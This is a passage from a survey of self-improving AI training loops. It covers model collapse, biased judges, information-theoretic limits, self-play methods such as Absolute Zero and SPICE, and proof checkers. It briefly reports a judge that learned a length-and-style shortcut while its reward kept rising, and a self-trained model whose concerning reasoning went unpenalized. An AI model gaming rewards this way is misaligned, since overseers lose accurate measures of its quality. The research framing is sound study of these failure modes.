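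Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds with an image model and a classifier that recognizes ten kinds of object. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing only airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever object it identified. This wasn't meant to favor any kind of object, but the proportions of the ten kinds became steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some than others.

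Mixing real images into each round kept the proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose somewhat. The researchers prove that the model stays close to the original data if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. With four outputs, the limit is 25%. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when some of the choices were malicious.

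The proof assumes the preference stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes a loop in which people's tastes also change in response to the model, and lists drifting preferences as another risk.

Variety can shrink even if the checker tests only for correctness. In Rad and colleagues' model of reinforcement learning, the correct method that was most common at the start displaces the other correct methods, even with a perfect checker. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, by contrast, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative proportions.

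### Sharp threshold or smooth change

Feng and colleagues' theory predicts complete success or complete failure, while in Yi and colleagues' theory the result changes gradually with the checker's bias. One reason is the amount of data. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) repeats the two-class analysis, letting the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples. The switch between failure and success then becomes gradual, and the sharp threshold is the special case of unlimited data per feature. With limited data, some noise remains in the average. Near the threshold the signal is almost zero, so this noise has a large effect, which makes accuracy pass gradually through 50%.

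The other reason is that the two checkers make different kinds of mistakes. In the threshold theorem, the chance of accepting an example depends only on its true and given labels, so the checker's mistakes are spread over all kinds of examples and average out. This is how a checker that accepts 60% of wrong labels can still produce a perfect classifier. In the height example, the checker repeats the same bias every round, so more data only reproduces the checker's center more exactly.

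Some of Feng and colleagues' own simulations fit the second description. The checker's dividing line between the classes was tilted 15 degrees from the true one, and training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. Probably 10,000 examples were enough to remove most of the noise, and training on more mainly made the model learn the checker's tilt.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives exact error curves for tilted checkers with limited data. It also shows that, with an excellent checker, keeping easy examples works best for a weak generator and keeping hard ones works best for a strong generator.

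Like the labels in the threshold model, preference labels have only two possible values. But a judge tends to make mistakes on the same kinds of answers, so the threshold applies to each kind separately. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the judge orders 90% of these correctly, but only 40% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of pair learns the wrong preference for the second kind, because most of its labels there are wrong. If the judge's mistakes were spread randomly across all pairs, a model with enough data could learn the right preference for both kinds.

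As a judge's bias grows, its accuracy falls below 50% on more kinds of pairs, and the trained model gets worse in many small steps. The smooth theory therefore describes the overall result for preference labels better, even if each step happens at a threshold.

Gupta and Joshi cite a test that fits this account. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the errors had been random, 81% accuracy would normally have been more than enough to improve the model.

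*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar unevenness in program tests that were too lenient. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive. But nearly half of the reward for programs that should have failed went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on particular tasks.

The height example applies when a judge prefers a particular amount of some quality, such as length. A judge that likes answers of about 300 words best will lead a model to write about 300 words. If the judge instead always prefers the longer of two answers, Ferbach and colleagues' theory is the better guide. It predicts that selection continues until the model writes the longest answers it can.

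## New information entering each round

An outside checker can improve a labeling loop only if its verdicts contain information about the truth that the model could not have worked out from its own outputs. Running code seems to provide such information and self-grading seems not to, but whether this is right in either case depends on what counts as new information.

### The data processing inequality

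Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If X is the truth about a task and Z is a model's weights, the *mutual information* I(X; Z) is the number of bits the weights reveal about the truth. Under the *data processing inequality*, processing Z cannot raise this number unless the processing also uses something else that depends on X.

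Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a loop in which the model of round t, Zₜ, produces all the training data for the next model:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

Sampling the answers at random doesn't help, because random numbers reveal nothing about the task. If an outside signal S also shapes the data, the limit becomes:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

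The last term is the information the signal carries about the truth that the weights don't already contain. It shrinks as the model learns from the signal, so a source that never changes can add less with each round.

Even under the first inequality, the model's answers can still become more accurate, because the inequality limits the information in the weights rather than the accuracy of the answers. In the earlier three-vote example, a single attempt by the initial model was right 58% of the time, which provides 0.02 bits of information about the truth. Sampling many attempts identifies the model's favored answer, which was right 70% of the time and provides 0.12 bits.

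Training on majority votes can therefore raise accuracy from 58% to that example's ceiling of 70% without adding any information to the weights.

### Information that a model holds but can't use

The inequality describes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show what this leaves out with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so the encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. But only the plain text helps a real reader predict what the sender will do. Their measure of *usable information* counts only what a limited set of predictors, V, can extract from data D about a target Y:

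I_V(D → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | D)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty left for the best predictor in V when it can't see the data, and H_V(Y | D) is the uncertainty left when it can. Decryption raises the difference between them from about zero to a useful amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because decryption only makes existing information easier to use.

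Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its weights hold megabytes of strategy that nobody could get just by reading the rules. By classical measures of information, it still learned almost nothing, because the rules fit into a short program and already determine which moves are best.

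But computation doesn't always produce something learnable. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict rows of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a fixed updating rule. One rule was so simple that the models mastered it quickly and learned little. A second produced patterns that they never learned to predict. With a third, they kept improving throughout training because the patterns mixed randomness with structure. Generating the patterns took about the same computation for all three rules. The researchers caution that their measure of learnable structure doesn't indicate whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

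*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a good skeptical reply, arguing that there is no reason for a model to improve if it only learns to reproduce its own outputs. To improve, a system must propose changes and judge them by something other than resemblance to its existing outputs, and that criterion must stay meaningful as the system changes. AlphaZero has such a criterion because the rules of chess determine who won. Both sides can therefore accept AlphaZero's success, and they disagree mainly about how far the same approach extends.

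Limits on computing power also affect how to read the formula with S. The output of a Python program follows from its code and the rules of Python, which a language model has learned from its training text. Running the program would reveal almost nothing to a reader with unlimited time, so I(X; S | Zₜ) would be close to zero. Running it helps a real model because the model makes mistakes when it traces the program itself. A useful definition of new information therefore has to include the results of computations the model can't do reliably, along with facts missing from its weights.

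A model that can check proofs could keep learning mathematics for a long time without further data, because theorems follow from axioms. But it would need new data to learn the result of last night's match, or which of two apologies a customer would prefer, however much computation it used.

### Models that train on their own unchecked text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describes the simplest test of a closed loop, in which each model learns from text that the previous model wrote, with no judge. Rare events disappear first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences misses it 37% of the time. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase gives it a probability of zero, so the phrase can't return in later rounds.

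Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After training on real text, the model reached a perplexity of 34. It then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, the next model trained on those continuations, and this repeated for nine generations.

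The models trained only on generated text became 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training data and trained for longer, performance dropped only slightly. Their method of generating text favored likely continuations, which probably made rare ones disappear faster.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers rarely throw old data away. They analyzed linear regression in which each model labels the training examples for the next and adds fresh random noise. If the first model, which learns from real data, has squared error E, then after n models:

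error if new data replace old = n · E

error if data accumulate = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E

With accumulation, the labels from round i make up a share 1/i of the data when they are first added, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum over all rounds never exceeds 1.645. The middle column of the table shows results for models trained on equally large datasets whose labels all come from the latest model.

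| Models trained | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 E | 1.00 E | 1.00 E |
| 2 | 2.00 E | 1.50 E | 1.25 E |
| 10 | 10.00 E | 2.93 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100.00 E | 5.19 E | 1.63 E |

Small language models that wrote children's stories behaved as the theory predicts. Their test loss rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Image models still got worse when their data accumulated, but much more slowly than when it was replaced.

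The bound limits how much worse the models can get, but it doesn't guarantee improvement, and the first model in the table is the best one. The bound also holds only if the errors are random. Suppose each model's labels also contain the same systematic error b, as they might with a biased judge. By the same equations, the bias after n models is (n − 1) · b with replacement and (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) · b with accumulation. After 100 models, that is 99b with replacement and about 4.2b with accumulation. Keeping the original data slows the drift a great deal, but the bias still grows without limit.

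These experiments used small models, and more capable ones might do better. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its training on them. The table shows the runs in which the models wrote without a prompt. The task score is an average over six standard tests.

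| Round | 7B, tasks | 7B, perplexity | 13B, tasks | 13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 59.9% | 11.04 | 65.3% | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5% | 11.34 | 64.5% | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9% | 11.65 | 64.2% | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6% | 11.84 | 63.6% | 10.24 |

The only improvement was one dip in the larger model's perplexity, which may be an artifact. A separate comparison showed a slight rise for the same model and round. Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens of real text didn't change the outcome. Selecting texts by how predictable they were to the 7B model didn't either, although using the middle third left that model's task score at 59.9%.

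To rule out a fault in the training itself, Nakamura and colleagues continued training on a billion tokens of real text from a second collection. This raised the 7B model's average task score to 60.6%. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3%, avoiding the decline, and its perplexity fell.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the loops reported to work probably do so because human-designed pipelines bring in outside intelligence. Their experiment shows that repetition alone isn't enough, but they didn't test any of those pipelines. Majority voting improved several models for a while without any outside verdicts. People did write the questions and the program that extracts the final answers, so whether majority voting is a counterexample depends on how much of that work counts as outside intelligence.

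A pipeline can also extract more from data the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method in which a model improves its own pretraining by writing synthetic text from existing documents, without a stronger teacher model.

### Self-play with and without an outside answer key

In self-play, a model both writes and solves problems, so it needs a source of reference answers. The methods compared here differ mainly in where those answers come from. R-Zero uses the solver's majority vote, Absolute Zero runs code, and SPICE takes answers from documents.

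Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one model both roles and let Python settle every answer:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it, after seeing some of its earlier examples. At the very start, the only example is a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. Python runs the program twice. It discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs.
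3. The model, now as solver, gets the task with one part missing, which may be the output, the input or the program.
4. Python checks the answer, and reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles.

Suppose the program adds the last two numbers in a list, and the input is [3, 5, 8]. Python returns 13. If the solver is given 13 and has to find an input, [0, 6, 7] is just as correct, and Python accepts it.

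The problem-writer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts the solver gets right, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. It therefore earns most for problems that are barely solvable. With code-trained Qwen2.5 models, Zhao and colleagues measured these changes on standard tests, none of which they used for training:

| Model size | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 40.7% |
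| 7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 40.2% → 50.4% |
| 14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 40.1% → 53.3% |

The 7B model beat the best comparable model tested, which scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 curated examples. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model seemed to level off, while the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps.

R-Zero has no equivalent of Python to supply answers, and its incentives increase the risk of wrong labels. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, rewards the problem-writer when the solver is uncertain, as measured by eight attempts. A majority vote is least reliable on these problems, so a loop that combines this reward with majority-vote labels favors the problems it is most likely to mislabel. When Python supplies the answers, the labels stay correct however much the solver's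 attempts disagree.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to subjects where no program can compute the answer. The problem-writer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The same model, acting as the solver, has to answer without seeing the passage. The problem-writer's reward is highest, at 1.0, when four of the solver's eight attempts are right. It drops to 0.37 when one or seven are right, and to 0.04 when none or all eight are.

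Average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Two models from another family gained 10.5 and 11.9 points.

The next table shows how the three methods progressed during training. The R-Zero row repeats the earlier figures from *R-Diverse*. Each row uses a different measure, so only the directions of change are comparable.

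| Method | Source of the answers | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | Math average fell from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 after round 5 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 7B and 14B models still improving after 200 steps, 3B level |
| SPICE | Documents | Success on questions from the step-200 problem-writer rose from 55% to 85% by step 640 |

SPICE's problem-writer also improved over the same steps. A solver frozen at step 200 correctly answered 55% of the problem-writer's early questions but only 35% of its later ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* also reports that the solver's training score dropped sharply whenever a batch of harder questions arrived. A falling training score can therefore mean that the problems got harder rather than that the labels got worse.

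Liu and colleagues also ran all three methods on the same four base models, and SPICE scored highest on every one. It also outperformed a version in which a fixed model with 32 billion parameters wrote the questions without documents. This is good evidence that documents help, but it is less clear why, because removing them makes the questions less varied as well as the answers less reliable. The tests also gave SPICE an advantage over Absolute Zero, which trains only on code.

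Documents are a weaker check than Python. The model itself picks the answer out of the passage, and the grading program checks only whether the solver's answer matches that one. If the problem-writer misreads a passage, or the passage is wrong, the solver learns the mistake.

An outside source of information also does not guarantee steady progress. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained agents that search for information, with a problem-writer and a solver improving together. Most of the gains came early, and rounds after the second added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026), by contrast, trained a model on images and text without any external data, and the model was still improving in its fifth round. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in visual mathematics over three rounds, and the reported average reached 56.6% after five. Whether a loop uses outside data is therefore a poor predictor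 of when it will level off, partly because a loop with "no external data" can still have an external check, as in Absolute Zero.

### Proof checkers and human labels

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. A model can write thousands of candidate proofs and train on those that pass. Li and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which used this approach to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. They also describe LegoNE, in which a language model proposes algorithms for finding approximate equilibria in games and a formal analyzer certifies how well each one is guaranteed to perform. It found algorithms with better guarantees than any designed by people. LegoNE doesn't retrain the model, so its success comes entirely from proposing and checking algorithms.

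A proof checker verifies that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses what the person who wrote the problem meant. If a model also translates the problems into formal language, its translation errors remain in the labels.

Even a small number of fresh human labels can help. In one experiment described earlier, correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented a collapse. In another, labeling 1% of a dataset was enough to choose a good stopping point. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that aligned a model with only 1,000 varied examples. One explanation, which *Continually self-improving AI* supports, is that pretrained models already have strong reasoning abilities and a few examples bring them out. A thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 1,000 bits, which can be enough to select among behaviors a model already has but is far too little to teach it thousands of unfamiliar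 facts.

### Why preference and safety labels benefit less

A preference label often combines several kinds of judgment, so an outside check usually covers only part of it. A developer can run the code in an answer, but no program can determine whether a refusal was reasonable. Training can therefore improve the parts that can be checked while the rest still depends on the model's own judgments.

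Safety labels have the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Absolute Zero, the model occasionally wrote reasoning that they found concerning, and they called for safety-aware training. Python's verdicts depended only on whether the answer was correct, so they did not penalize such reasoning.

People also disagree about what they prefer, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that models mostly stop improving at writing because of this disagreement. If 60% of readers want a blunt answer and 40% want a gentle one, no single label can match the preferences of more than 60% of them, no matter how many readers a developer asks. More labels can still show which readers want which answer, but only if the loop records who gave each label.

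In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether leading AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that progress is fastest where reliable checks exist. It is indirect evidence about labels, though, because a research project also requires planning and persistence over a long period.

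The gap would matter less if judging skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to the rest. Some carry over between checkable subjects. Absolute Zero's two main 7B models were trained on code but gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Li and colleagues describe JudgeRLVR, a judge that was trained only on right-or-wrong verdicts in mathematics and then judged code, logic and general reasoning better than judges trained with subject-specific rewards. They attribute this to the simplicity of the verdict, which doesn't tie the judge to one subject or style. But none of these results extends to preferences or safety, where a judge would need a standard other than correctness.

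A judge may also carry over the wrong lesson. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct solutions from Gemini, which were long, and incorrect ones from MiMo, which were terse. The judge learned to recognize length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Balancing the sources fixed the problem. The researchers could discover the shortcut because the task had correct answers to compare with. A judge of tone or harm could learn the same shortcut with no such test to expose it.

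Written criteria can provide some of the missing stability. Li and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions using a judge that checked each response against a list of requirements, such as a length limit. When the judge scored 1,000 responses 16 times each, it gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the responses. The trained model still did well on unfamiliar tasks, which the researchers attribute to the judge's errors being random.

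In a second experiment, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each version trained on the previous version's output. The judge became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it judged never changed. Li and colleagues present this as the decline that the data processing inequality predicts. The inequality allows this decline but doesn't require it, and doesn't explain why this judge became stricter while the self-rewarding judges became more lenient.

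Fixed criteria prevent a judge from changing its standard, but they provide the same information every round. Running each new program in Python can produce a new result, whereas a list of principles doesn't settle cases its writers didn't foresee. In those cases, training has to rely on the model's interpretation until a person supplies a new label.
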